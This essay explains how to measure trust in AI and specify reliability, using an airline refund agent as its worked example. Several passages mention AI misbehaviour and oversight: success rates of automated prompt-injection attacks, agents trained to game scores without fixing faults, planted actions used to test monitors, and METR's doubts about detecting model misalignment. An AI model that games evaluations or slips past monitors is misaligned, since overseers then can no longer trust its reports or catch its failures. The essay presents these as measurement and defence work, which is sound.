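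Even a well-estimated decline in disengagements may not mean that the cars are safer. As Zhao and colleagues point out, safety drivers may come to trust an improving car and become less able to take over when needed. The airline would have the same problem if it measured failures by counting its clerks' corrections, because the count would also fall if the clerks checked less carefully.

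## Can trust in an AI system be measured?

When the airline's clerks check the refund agent's work less carefully, they have come to trust it more, whether or not it has improved. Their trust is distinct from the agent's trustworthiness, which is a property of the system. Steinmetz, Naugle and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Trust Calibration Maturity Model* that users should trust a system as much as it deserves and no more. To find out whether its clerks do, the airline has to measure both their trust and the agent's trustworthiness.

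A survey of users measures only their trust in the agent, so it can miss a large drop in reliability. Suppose 90% of 1,000 passengers say that they trust the agent, with a margin of error of about two percentage points. If the agent's reliability then drops from 99.9% to 99%, its failures increase tenfold, but only another 0.9% of passengers get a wrong refund. Some of them would have no reason to stop trusting the agent, because it refunded them too much, and even if all of them did stop, the survey could easily miss the change.

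People can also become more confident as their results get worse. In the five experiments in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants had access to AI advice that was usually wrong. They almost stopped answering "I don't know" and reported higher confidence. When they were not paid for accuracy, they were right about a third as often as people without the advice. Judging that AI system by its users' confidence would therefore have made an unreliable system look reliable.

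### NIST's trust formula

The most explicit attempt to put trust into a formula is a draft NIST report from March 2021, Stanton and Jensen's *Trust and Artificial Intelligence*. For a user u, a system s and a context a,

T(u, s, a) = UTP(u) × PST(u, s, a).

UTP, or User Trust Potential, is the user's general tendency to trust AI. It depends on personality, culture, age, gender, technical competence and experience with other AI systems. Stanton and Jensen include it partly because Muir, an early researcher on trust in automation, observed that some people used cash machines and others didn't. The machines were the same, so the difference had to lie in the people.

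PST, or Perceived System Trustworthiness, is the quality of the user's experience (UX) multiplied by perceived technical trustworthiness (PTT). The second of these adds up nine characteristics: accuracy, reliability, resiliency, objectivity, security, explainability, safety, accountability and privacy. The formula is

PTT = Σ p_c × s_c, where p_c = q_c / Σ q_i and s_c = m_c / r_a.

The user rates the importance of each characteristic from 1 to 10 (q_c). A characteristic's weight, or pertinence (p_c), is its rating divided by the sum of all the ratings. Its sufficiency (s_c) is its measured value (m_c) divided by the risk of the context (r_a), which is also on a scale from 1 to 10.

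Stanton and Jensen compare a doctor using a diagnostic system in critical care with a student using a music recommender. Both systems are 90% accurate.

| | Doctor | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | 10 | 2 |
| Pertinence of accuracy | 9/65 = 0.138 | 9/44 = 0.205 |
| Sufficiency of accuracy | 0.09 | 0.45 |
| Contribution of accuracy | 0.012 | 0.092 |
| Sum for all nine characteristics | 0.074 | 0.288 |

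The draft gives the doctor's pertinence as 0.12, an arithmetic error corrected in the table, and omits the sums in the last row. The same accuracy contributes over seven times as much to the student's trust as to the doctor's.

The contrast is sensible, but the formula exaggerates it. Every characteristic is divided by the same risk, so PTT is a weighted average divided by r_a. At a risk of 10, a system with perfect marks on all nine characteristics would score only 0.1. Stanton and Jensen interpret T as the likelihood that the user will trust the system, so a doctor would have at most a 10% chance of trusting a flawless diagnostic system. The student's music recommender scores 0.288 despite getting zero for objectivity, accountability and privacy.

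Adding up the characteristics also lets strengths make up for serious weaknesses. The doctor gives accountability the highest possible rating, and the diagnostic system scores zero on it. A perfect accountability score would raise the total only from 0.074 to 0.089, although a doctor who has to answer for the diagnosis might refuse to use the system. Because UX is a multiplier, raising it from 0.6 to 0.9 with a better interface would increase trust by half without improving the diagnoses. People may well behave this way, but it means that T is not evidence about the system.

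The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's note *Understanding "Trustworthy" AI* also points out that the draft doesn't define its nine factors. VentureBeat's *NIST's proposal to evaluate trust in AI models faces significant challenges* (2021) describes an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani, who used misleading explanations to win users' trust in a system that relied on prohibited attributes such as race. In an IBM experiment, confidence scores increased people's trust in a system's predictions but did not improve their decisions.

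Stanton and Jensen called the multiplication illustrative and listed seven open questions, including how to rate risk and what scale to use for sufficiency. In NIST's announcement, Stanton asked for research that could validate the model experimentally. NIST withdrew the draft on 4 January 2023 without giving a reason in its notice. It keeps the project page online for historical purposes and describes the project as foundational for its newer research on measuring user trust.

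### Scoring how well people know a system

Steinmetz and colleagues, mostly at Sandia National Laboratories with some at Los Alamos, score what people know about a system instead of how they feel about it. Their model has five dimensions, each with four levels, from "not addressed" to "comprehensive". An expert chooses a user and a task. The system must meet all of a level's criteria to reach that level. In their main example, a nuclear non-proliferation analyst asks ChatGPT, running GPT-4, about nuclear science.

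| Dimension | Level | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Performance characterization | 2 | Benchmark results exist, but not for nuclear science |
| Bias and robustness quantification | 2 | Researchers have studied both, but not on this task |
| Transparency | 1 | Users cannot inspect the model's weights |
| Safety and security | 2 | OpenAI tests its safeguards but keeps the details private |
| Usability | 3 | The interface is intuitive and well documented |

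The score for performance characterization reflects how well a system's performance has been measured, not how good that performance is. PhaseNet, a model that detects seismic waves, reaches level 3 because researchers have measured it on the target task and estimated the uncertainty. It finds about 80% of the signals it should, give or take five percentage points. A refund agent that fails on 20% of requests could likewise outscore a nearly perfect one that nobody has tested on refunds. The score can help an airline decide how far to believe a vendor's figures, as long as the airline also looks at the failure rate.

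Steinmetz and colleagues accept that their broad criteria leave room for subjective judgement. The transparency score may also be of little help in choosing between commercial agents, because any agent whose model has private weights would get a 1 if scored by the same reasoning as ChatGPT.

### Continuous evidence

A maturity score can go out of date the next time the system is updated. Lupo, Vo and Locke (2026), in *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)*, propose recalculating trustworthiness continuously, much as security teams monitor their networks. An organisation starts with a claim, such as "this agent protects personal data", and divides it into objectives, risks and tests. Each test produces a stream of successes and failures. The software combines these results using weighted averages, level by level from the tests up to the claim, and compares the result at each level with a threshold.

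Before presenting their own framework, Lupo and colleagues scored thirteen existing ones from 0 to 5 on governance, operations and audit. A score of 4 requires reusable risk thresholds, a continuous flow of evidence and a rule for combining that evidence. None of the thirteen scored 4 or higher in all three areas.

| Framework | Governance | Operations | Audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| CapAI | 3 | 2 | 2 |
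| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| ALTAI, the EU's self-assessment list | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Hybrid-DLT, based on a blockchain ledger | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| TAIP | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Lupo and colleagues designed the scale themselves and acknowledge that it could favour their framework. The scale measures how ready a framework is for automation, so a low score does not show that the framework gives bad advice.

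Their worked example is an imaginary firm that uses Microsoft 365 Copilot. The data-protection branch scores 0.85 and passes its threshold of 0.80. The branch for prompt injection and misuse scores 0.77 and fails, because automated attacks succeed in three attempts out of ten. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the total is

0.6 × 0.85 + 0.4 × 0.77 = 0.818,

which is above the board's threshold of 0.80. The system passes as "Green with Exceptions".

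Lupo and colleagues recognise that a total can hide a local failure, but say the failed branch stays visible and triggers mandatory repairs. Until those repairs are made, though, the total is a poor guide to whether the firm should keep the system running. If the data-protection branch had scored a perfect 1, the system would have passed even with 84% of the attacks succeeding. Some of the tests also check only that a control is switched on, which is weaker evidence than a count of the failures it prevents.

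### Watching what people do

Researchers can also measure how people act on a system's output. Appropriate reliance means avoiding both over-reliance, which is accepting wrong output, and under-reliance, which is rejecting correct output. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance, and they argue that trust scores are no substitute for measuring it. For instance, a clerk may distrust a system but have to use it anyway.

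The share of refunds on which clerk and agent agree is not enough either. If the agent gets 100 refunds in 10,000 wrong and the clerk approves everything, the clerk makes the right decision 99% of the time but catches no errors. In most experiments, participants therefore answer alone first, then see the AI's advice and may change their answer. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) uses two common measures:

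relative AI reliance = switches to the AI's right answer / cases where the person was wrong and the AI right

relative self-reliance = right answers kept / cases where the person was right and the AI wrong.

A clerk who always defers to the agent scores 1 and 0, and a clerk who never listens to it scores 0 and 1.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment in which 240 people judged used-car prices with help from an AI system that combined photos and technical specifications. All participants saw the system's overall advice, and some also saw separate verdicts based on the photos and on the specifications. Some in both groups received written explanations. The advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the two verdicts agreed, so agreement did not indicate that the advice was correct.

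| | Overall advice only | With separate verdicts and explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Followed right advice | 67.8% | 77.4% |
| Overrode wrong advice | 43.8% | 35.4% |
| Appropriate reliance | 61.8% | 66.9% |

The drop in overriding could be due to chance, but participants showed no sign of getting better at spotting errors. The separate verdicts changed participants' behaviour only when the verdicts agreed, and then people were more willing to follow the advice, whether it was right or wrong. Appropriate reliance rose because right advice was three times as common as wrong advice. Someone who accepted all the advice would have scored 75%, higher than either group. If the advice had been right only half the time and participants had behaved as they did, the two groups' scores would have been almost equal, at 55.8% and 56.4%.

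Reliance also varies between tasks. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answering questions with AI help gave up a correct answer for a wrong AI suggestion 1.7% of the time, and missed 3.9% of their chances to benefit from correct help. When the AI systems agreed on a wrong answer, teams gave up a correct one more than 10% of the time. An airline would therefore have to test its own clerks on its own refunds. Published rates may not transfer, especially since 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used novices as participants.

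### One score or several?

The case for a composite score is that the airline has to combine the evidence anyway to decide whether to deploy the agent. Written weights are easier to challenge than a manager's hunch, and a falling total can prompt an investigation. Lupo and colleagues compare their total to a supermarket bill, which adds different items into one sum. But the items on a bill are all priced in the same currency, and there is no agreed way to convert a privacy breach and an hour of downtime into a common unit.

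*Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (Bosch, Kazman and colleagues, 2026) replaces its authors' earlier five-level scale for organisations with eight separate dimensions, including the scope of an agent's authority, human oversight and traceability. Bosch and colleagues concluded that a single scale hid important differences after interviewing 18 senior practitioners about AI in software engineering. The interviews included an automotive architect who aims for 10⁻⁸ failures per hour and a government ministry where 94% of staff use generative AI daily while officials are still writing the policies. In the new model, a higher level is not always better. For example, heavy oversight of an agent that can only draft text may just slow people down. Bosch and colleagues offer the model as a hypothesis for others to test, since 18 interviews can't show which arrangements work best.

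The airline can still make a single decision from separate figures by setting a minimum for each property and refusing any agent that misses one. Lupo and colleagues use a similar rule to compare frameworks, so strength in governance cannot make up for weakness in audit. If they had applied it to the Copilot example, the system would have failed. Minimums are harder to agree on than an average, but they prevent good data protection from making up for an agent's vulnerability to hijacking.

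### Trust as willingness to delegate

In *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026), DeBardeleben, a researcher at Los Alamos, defines trust as "willingness to delegate under uncertainty when the risk has been assessed and bounded". An airline trusts a clerk partly because the clerk could be fired for a dishonest refund. An AI agent faces no such penalty, so the airline has to rely on limits and checks.

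Some of those limits are easy to express in numbers. If the payment system blocks refunds above $500 and stops the agent after 400 refunds a day, the airline can lose at most $200,000 a day through the agent's payments. DeBardeleben also wants institutions to assess how easily they could undo an action and how likely they are to notice a failure. He proposes testing the whole deployment:

- **Does the monitor catch a risky change?** The airline could plant refunds to the wrong account among real ones. If the monitor catches 59 out of 59, the airline can say with 95% confidence that it misses at most 5% of such refunds.
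- **Does the agent stop when its authority is unclear?** Testers could submit requests that the fare rules don't settle and count how often it pays anyway.
- **Does the audit record show growing authority?** Over several weeks, testers could widen the agent's permissions in small steps and see whether an auditor notices.
- **Does rollback work under stress?** The airline could approve a wrong change on purpose in a test copy of its system, then time how long staff take to reverse it under heavy traffic.

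The permissions the airline grants show how willing it is to delegate. If it raises the refund limit from $500 to $5,000, it is trusting the agent with ten times as much money per decision, whatever its managers would say in a survey. The tests help show whether the higher limit is justified, but they can't cover dangers nobody has considered, and DeBardeleben warns that controls cannot make up for a badly underestimated risk. If the airline has never thought about passengers who claim the same refund through a travel agency, it won't include such a case among the 59 it plants, and the monitor's perfect record will be no evidence that it would catch one.

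## How is a reliability requirement written, and who decides the number?

An airline that wants to raise its agent's refund limit must first specify how often the agent may fail. Engineers in older industries write such requirements routinely. In an overview of functional safety, IEC (2022) gives the example of a pressure vessel. When the pressure reaches 2.6 bar, a valve must open within two seconds and reduce the risk of a rupture by a factor of 150. The first part of this requirement describes what the valve must do, and the second sets how reliably it must do it, allowing at most one failure in 150 emergencies.

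### Safety integrity levels

The valve example follows IEC 61508, the general standard for safety functions that rely on electronics or software, such as emergency shutdowns and railway signals. Engineers estimate how often an accident would happen without the safety function, decide how often they could tolerate it, and require the function to reduce accidents to that rate. The required performance falls into one of four bands, called safety integrity levels (SILs).

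| Level | Low demand: chance of failing when called on | High demand or continuous: dangerous failures per hour | Risk reduction (low demand) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 10 to 100 |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 10,000 to 100,000 |

These bands appear in the final draft of the first edition (IEC, 1997) and stayed the same in the second edition (IEC, 2010). A low-demand function, such as an emergency shutdown, has to act at most about once a year, and high demand covers functions that act more often. The two columns of failure figures differ by a factor of 10,000, which is close to the 8,760 hours in a year, so they roughly agree for a function that has to act once a year.

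Even specialists misquote the figures. Rabanser and colleagues give the SIL 4 limit as a dangerous-failure probability below 10⁻⁵, which is ten times too strict for low-demand systems. One of IEC's own slides describes a safety function that reduces fatal accidents from one every 10 years to one every 800 years. That is a risk reduction factor of 80, which is SIL 1, but a caption on the slide labels it SIL 2.

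A SIL applies to a function, so "a SIL 2 language model" is meaningless until someone specifies what the model has to prevent. IEC also bars engineers from claiming a failure probability below 10⁻⁵ on demand, or a failure rate below 10⁻⁹ per hour, for any single system. They can claim lower figures only by combining systems that are sufficiently independent. They can treat systems as independent without a special analysis only if the systems use different methods and different types of equipment, share no parts or services whose failure could endanger them all, share no maintenance or test procedures, and are physically separate. Two copies of one language model checking each other's refunds would violate nearly all of these conditions.

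Strictly, the refund agent is outside the scope of IEC 61508. Ladkin (2008), in *An Overview of IEC 61508 on E/E/PE Functional Safety*, notes that the standard defines harm as injury or damage to people's health. In 2007 an Airbus A340 overran the runway at Quito and had to be scrapped, but nobody was hurt, so the accident was not a "hazardous event" under the standard. An airline can use the standard's method for refunds, but it needs its own list of harms.

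### One failure per billion hours

Regulators derived aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours from the accident record. Serious accidents used to happen about once per million flight hours, and aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of them, or one per 10 million hours for all systems together. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that if a large aircraft has 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, each may occur at most once per billion hours to keep the total within that rate.

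The limit of one failure per billion flight hours applies to a single failure condition, such as the loss of all flight controls, and not to the whole aircraft. The figure of 100 such conditions per aircraft is a round assumption. An aircraft with 1,000 of them, each exactly at its limit, would have a fatal accident every million hours on average, which is no better than the old record.

Nobody can test an aircraft for a billion hours before selling it, so manufacturers calculate the probability of failure from data on its parts. The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B*, the US regulator's guidance on system safety analysis, covers the calculation and how to justify its assumptions and data. An airline could calculate a failure rate for its payment servers in the same way, but a language model has no list of parts with known failure rates to calculate from.

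### Error budgets

Web companies set looser targets and check them continually. They call such a target a service-level objective (SLO), which Google's *Implementing SLOs* describes as a target level for a service's reliability. The error budget is the number of failures the target allows. For example, a target of 99.9% allows 10 failures in a month with 10,000 requests.

Under Google's *Example Error Budget Policy*, a team may release new versions while its service meets its reliability objective. In the example, this means daily releases for the servers and weekly releases for the apps. If the service has exceeded its error budget over the past four weeks, the team halts all changes except the most urgent fixes. Google says the policy gives the team permission to concentrate on reliability and is not a punishment.

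This works well for a website with millions of page loads, but the airline's budget is so small that chance strongly affects whether the agent stays within it. An agent that fails on average once per 1,000 requests would exceed a budget of 10 failures in 42% of months. A budget also treats all failures as equal, even though a passenger can reload a failed page and the airline can't easily recover money sent to a stranger.

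### Why software gets a process instead of a probability

Hardware wears out more or less at random, so engineers can predict its failures from the records of similar parts. A software fault is present from the first day and causes a failure whenever the software receives an input that triggers it. The IEC calls such failures systematic, and it puts failures caused by wrong specifications, human error and bad maintenance in the same group.

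IEC accepts that engineers can use reliability prediction only for hardware. For systematic faults, the standard prescribes methods of specification, design, review and testing, which become more demanding at higher levels. Software "developed to SIL 3" has therefore been written and checked in the way the standard requires for that level, but its failure probability may not have been measured.

Some evidence supports this attention to process. IEC cites a study by Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) of 34 incidents involving control systems. The primary cause was the specification in 44% of them, changes after commissioning in 20%, design and implementation in 15%, operation and maintenance in 15%, and installation in 6%. Almost two thirds of the failures were built in before the system entered service, and a failure-rate calculation for the hardware would have missed most of them.

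Machine learning weakens the process approach. A reviewer can compare conventional code with its specification line by line, but a neural network's behaviour comes from training, and nobody can check the fare rules by reading its weights. Testers can, however, run an agent on thousands of varied requests and count its failures. If the requirement is one failure in 1,000, that count is better evidence than any certificate about how the developer worked, but neither is enough if the requirement is one in a billion.

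*Functional safety and AI systems*, a technical report that ISO and IEC published as TR 5469 in 2024, sorts AI technology into three classes. In Class I, engineers can apply existing safety standards as they are. In Class II, those standards don't fully apply, but engineers can find additional methods to fill the gap. In Class III, no known methods are sufficient. The report also discusses protecting AI-controlled equipment with conventional safety functions, which is probably the most practical route for a refund agent. It contains only guidance, but ISO and IEC intend its successor, TS 22440, to add requirements.

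Two other documents, both about vehicles, set no failure rate for an AI model, so the manufacturer has to choose and defend one. Under ISO/PAS 8800, from December 2024, carmakers derive requirements for an AI component from the hazards identified for the whole vehicle, manage its training data throughout the data's life, and write an argument that the component is safe enough. UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous vehicles now in its third edition, is built around a safety case, which is a structured argument supported by evidence. Under this standard, manufacturers also use indicators after launch to check whether the argument's assumptions still hold.

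### An attempt at an AI reliability standard

The planned ISO/IEC specification for assessing AI reliability uses a "reliability level" to measure failure-free operation over a stated period. Both versions of its outline, ISO/IEC's *Outline for Form 4* (August 2024) and a later, cleaner *Outline for Form 4*, define the whole system's reliability as a "collective measure" of its levels in different modes of operation. The airline's agent might have one level for refunds and another for rebooking, but the outline gives no rule for combining them.

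Assessors would estimate the level by fitting statistical models to failure data. The outline lists several models, and its first example, an analysis of self-driving cars by Min and colleagues, shows why one is not enough. One growth curve fitted the data from Waymo and Cruise best, another fitted Pony AI's and a third Zoox's. The August version also counted test results as evidence, but a later edit removed them and left only failure logs. A new agent has no failure logs, so this edit is hard to reconcile with the outline's statement elsewhere that assessment can take place before deployment.

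The outline excludes correctness, safety, robustness, fairness, security and ethics from reliability. Leaving out fairness makes sense because an agent could refuse valid claims from one group of passengers more often than from another without exceeding its total failure limit, and a single rate would not reveal the difference. Leaving out correctness is much harder to justify because, in one of its sample cases, the outline calls it a reliability failure when an AI agent proposes overlapping or otherwise incorrect meetings.

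Another example, about rules software in a bank, gives the software a suspiciously low 10⁻⁸ chance of running for an hour without failure. At a constant failure rate, that means a failure about every three minutes, which is hard to believe of a product that had passed extensive tests. If 10⁻⁸ was instead meant to be the chance of failing, the software was already far better than the later target of an 85% chance of running for 24 hours, and the bank had no need to find and fix 45 more faults.

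In the most useful sample case, a company buys access to a supplier's model. The supplier updates the model, and the output no longer has the format that the company's software expects. The company sees this as a reliability failure, while the supplier sees it as a question of quality. The supplier's product was a language model in the August version of the case and a forecasting model in the later one.

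The specification was still a working draft in May 2026, so for now an airline has to write its own.

### A specification for the airline's agent

Pan and colleagues advise engineers to write a reliability case before they give a system more autonomy. A reliability case is an argument, with evidence, that the system meets its requirement within its operating envelope. Its headings are intended function, envelope, failure definition, metrics, tests, monitoring, and the limits of the evidence, which Pan and colleagues illustrate with California's self-driving cars. The specification below uses the same headings for the refund agent, with invented but mutually consistent numbers.

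The failures come first, in four classes.

| Class | What counts | Limit per request | At 10,000 requests a month | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Wrong fare information, right refund | 1 in 100 | 100 a month | 95% |
| Serious | Wrong amount, unconfirmed booking change or skipped identity check | 1 in 1,000 | 10 a month | 95% |
| Severe | Money paid to the wrong person, or another passenger's data revealed | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 months | 90% |
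| Catastrophic | Booking records destroyed in bulk | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 83 years | 90% |

The skipped identity check comes from an example by Rabanser and colleagues. A caller volunteers a booking reference, and the agent changes the booking without checking who is calling. The caller is the real passenger, so no harm is done. The airline should still count this as a failure, because anyone who guessed a reference could have changed the booking.

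The other requirements are as follows.

| Element | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Intended function | Decide and pay refund claims under the published fare rules |
| Operating envelope | Bookings for up to nine people, refunds up to $500, requests in English, up to 1,000 requests a day, named versions of the model, prompts and tools |
| Handovers | All requests outside the envelope go to a clerk, and at most 10% of those inside it |
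| Main test | 4,742 different past requests in the same mix as real traffic, with at most 35 minor failures, 1 serious failure and 1 attempt at a severe one |
| Test of attempts | 29,956 replayed requests without one attempt at bulk deletion |
| Test of barriers | 299 planted severe actions and 2,995 planted bulk deletions, all blocked |
| Monitoring | A script recalculates refunds on standard tickets, and clerks check 300 random cases a month |
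| Error budget | More than 10 serious failures in a month trigger a review, and more than 15 halt updates and return every refund to clerks for approval |
| Immediate stop | Any severe or catastrophic failure |
| Retesting | Any change to the model, prompts, tools, permissions, fare rules or clerks' procedures, or a marked change in the mix of requests |

The main test allows one serious failure because a test that allowed none would reject too many good agents. An agent that fails once in 10,000 requests has a 92% chance of passing the main test, compared with 74% if the airline ran 2,995 tests and allowed no failures. The main test is longer and takes about 790 hours of clerks' time instead of 500.

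For the two worst classes, the airline can't gather enough evidence by counting disasters. Even at 90% confidence, it would need about 23 million clean requests to support the catastrophic limit directly. Instead, the specification divides the limit between the agent and a barrier:

P(records destroyed) = P(agent tries) × P(barrier fails | agent tries) ≤ 1/10,000 × 1/1,000 = 1 in 10 million.

The airline can check both factors with about 33,000 tests, and software can detect an attempted deletion without a clerk. The severe limit can be split the same way, into 1 in 1,000 for the agent and 1 in 100 for the barrier. Because each factor has 95% confidence, their product has at least 90% confidence. The barrier must be a permission or a rule in the database or payment system, where the agent cannot change it. The planted actions must also resemble what the agent would try, or the barrier's estimated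 failure rate will be too optimistic.

If clerks find no serious failure in a monthly spot check of 300 cases, the airline can conclude only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 100. It needs ten such months, with no update to the system, to support a rate below 1 in 1,000. The airline therefore has to rely on the script for most of the counting. Pan and colleagues also recommend a stronger response to more severe risks, ranging from extra logging to a request for human approval to isolating the system. They would judge these controls by the severe actions the controls miss, the burden of false alarms and the time the airline takes to contain a problem.

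The error budget has two thresholds because the number of failures varies by chance from month to month. An agent exactly at its limit has more than 15 serious failures in only 5% of months, while one that fails twice as often has more than 15 in 84% of months. Halting software changes, which is Google's remedy, won't help if the cause is an outdated fare table or a new kind of ticket, so in those cases the clerks have to take over approval.

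Retesting should start with the list of failures. Ladkin criticises IEC 61508 for giving hazard analysis a single stage in the system life cycle, because every stage of software development reveals new hazards. The designers of a level crossing can't ask what happens if the cable from the train sensor breaks until they have decided to use a cable. Similarly, if the airline gives its agent a tool for issuing vouchers, it has to ask what the agent could do wrong with vouchers before it reruns the old tests.

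### More autonomy, stricter limits

Rabanser and colleagues recommend that reliability requirements rise with an agent's autonomy. An inconsistent suggestion is only an annoyance if a person reviews and approves each output, but a failure reaches the customer if the agent's output is the final action. They argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system.

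The airline can turn this advice into numbers. Suppose clerks approve every refund and catch 60% of the agent's errors. To keep wrong refunds at 1 in 1,000 for the whole system, the agent may fail once in 400 requests. Without the clerks, the agent's limit becomes 1 in 1,000, which is only two and a half times stricter because the clerks miss 40% of errors. With an agent that is 90% reliable, the same clerks would let through 400 wrong refunds a month. Whether a 90% reliable agent is useful as an assistant therefore depends on how well people check its work, which the airline has to measure before it relaxes the requirement.

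The airline can also expand the agent's autonomy in steps. It might first let the agent draft refunds for clerks, then pay refunds of up to $100 alone, then up to $500, with a test to pass at each step. Rabanser and colleagues suggest minimum scores for consistency and safety before an organisation moves an agent from a pilot to production. They also warn that companies might train agents to score well without fixing the underlying faults, or treat a good score as sufficient reason to deploy. The airline's own failure counts are harder to game than a composite score, provided the people counting don't report to the people who want to launch the agent.

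### Where the number comes from

The usual first step is to multiply the probability of each failure by its cost. Suppose the airline's limits hold exactly and its losses are as follows.

| Class | Failures a month | Cost of each | Expected cost a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 100 | $5 | $500 |
| Serious | 10 | $80 | $800 |
| Severe | 0.1 | $20,000 | $2,000 |
| Catastrophic | 0.001 | $50 million | $50,000 |

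The rarest failure accounts for 94% of the expected cost. To reduce that cost to the level of the severe class, the airline could tighten the limit from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 250 million, but it would be very hard to demonstrate that the agent meets the new limit. The airline could also keep better backups. If these cut the loss per failure to $2 million, the expected cost would fall to $2,000 a month without any change to the agent. Ladkin makes a similar point about airbags, which reduce the harm from collisions without preventing them.

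But the $50,000 a month for destroyed records is an average. In 999 months out of 1,000 the airline loses nothing this way, and in the other it loses $50 million. If it has reserves of only $30 million, that loss bankrupts it, so the average is a poor guide to what it can afford. The average also depends heavily on a probability that nobody can measure directly. If the true rate is 1 in a million instead of 1 in 10 million, the expected cost is $500,000 a month, but the airline would probably see no difference in its records for years. For both reasons, the specification sets a separate limit for each class and does not let good performance in one make up for bad performance in another.

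The airline's own costs aren't enough to set the requirement, because passengers bear some of the harm. A passenger whose address reaches a violent former partner may lose far more than the $20,000 the airline pays in compensation. Someone also has to decide how much risk passengers should have to accept.

IEC 61508 gives little help in deciding the number. It defines tolerable risk as risk that is acceptable in a given context, "based on the current values of society". Ladkin objects that it doesn't specify who does the accepting or how to find out what society's values are. When he wrote, more than 5,000 people a year died on German roads, roughly 1 in 15,000 of the population, and people kept driving. If that means society accepted the risk, then by this definition the risk was tolerable, the roads were safe, and the police were going against society's values by campaigning to reduce the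 deaths.

In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) suggests that workers should normally face a yearly risk of death of at most 1 in 1,000, and members of the public at most 1 in 10,000. It treats a risk below about 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between those limits, companies must reduce risk as far as is "reasonably practicable", a phrase that an English court interpreted in 1949. This means they may stop only when a further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. According to Ladkin, the HSE uses compliance with IEC 61508 as a measure of whether a company has done enough.

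This approach sets a fixed ceiling and also requires further improvement where it is affordable. For the airline, the table of limits would be the ceiling. If a $10,000 change to the payment system would halve the number of severe failures, the airline would have to make it even if it already met those limits. A public authority set the HSE's numbers and can defend or revise them openly, whereas the airline's numbers, like those in Google's error budgets, come from the company that profits from the service.

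### Risk thresholds for frontier AI

Some researchers want numerical limits for the most capable AI models too. In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung distinguish risk thresholds from capability thresholds. A risk threshold limits the likelihood and severity of harm, for example to a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that a model contributes to an attack that kills 1,000 people. A capability threshold concerns what the model can do, such as guiding a novice through the production of a dangerous virus.

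"Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI" argues that risk thresholds are better in principle than capability thresholds, because harm is what people care about, but that estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable to decide directly whether a company may release a model. It recommends that companies set risk thresholds, use them to set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions. It also argues that regulators are ultimately the right people to set the risk thresholds.

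SaferAI, a French nonprofit, is among those trying to improve the estimates. Its paper *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) presents nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks. Each model divides an attack into steps. Human experts and language models acting as experts then estimate how an AI system with a given benchmark score would change the number of attackers, how often they attack, how likely they are to succeed and how much damage they do. A simulation combines the estimates and their uncertainty. Engineers use a similar method for nuclear plants, called probabilistic risk assessment, which traces chains of events from a first fault to an accident.

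The method makes assumptions visible, so a critic can challenge one step instead of the whole conclusion. But errors in the individual estimates multiply. If each of four estimates could be wrong by a factor of three, their product could be wrong by a factor of 81 when all the errors point the same way, and typically by about nine when they are independent. Nuclear engineers can narrow that range with failure records for pumps and valves, but experts assessing attacks that use new AI models have to rely far more on judgement.

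The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, sets out how developers should specify acceptable risk but gives no number. Developers of the most capable models who sign it agree to estimate the probability and severity of systemic risks, using words, scores or figures as they choose. They also define measurable risk tiers, based mainly on capabilities, and explain how they use them to decide whether a risk is acceptable, with a margin for error. The developer therefore proposes both the limit and the evidence for meeting it. This is reasonable while nobody can defend a common figure, but it means two companies can sign the same code and accept very different risks.

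A company and its reviewers can agree that a risk is low while much remains uncertain. In October 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's judgment that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models pursuing aims their developers did not intend). METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. It called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

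If Anthropic had written "below 1 in 10,000 a year" instead of "low", readers would have known what it meant and could have argued about whether that was low enough. The evidence would still have been missing, and the number might have made the judgement look like a measurement. The airline can defend its limit of 1 in 1,000 because it handles 10,000 refunds a month, but nobody has a comparable count of catastrophes.

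A numerical threshold is more useful if the developer works backwards from it, as the airline does with its booking records. The developer would have to say how much of the protection comes from the model being unable to cause the harm, how much from its tendency not to try, and how much from monitoring, and then test each part. Testers can plant harmful actions and count how many the monitors miss, which would address one of METR's doubts. Limited capability is the protection least likely to last, so a case that depends mainly on it needs a new review whenever the developer trains a more capable model.

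## Should AI deployments be run like critical infrastructure?

The airline's specification keeps severe failures rare with barriers around the agent, such as refund limits and permissions that stop it from deleting records. In August 2026, DeBardeleben made a general argument for such barriers, saying that institutions should often govern autonomous AI systems more like critical infrastructure than like moral actors. He says "often" because a harmless drafting assistant doesn't need the same controls as an agent that can alter records.

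### Consequences that an AI system cannot bear

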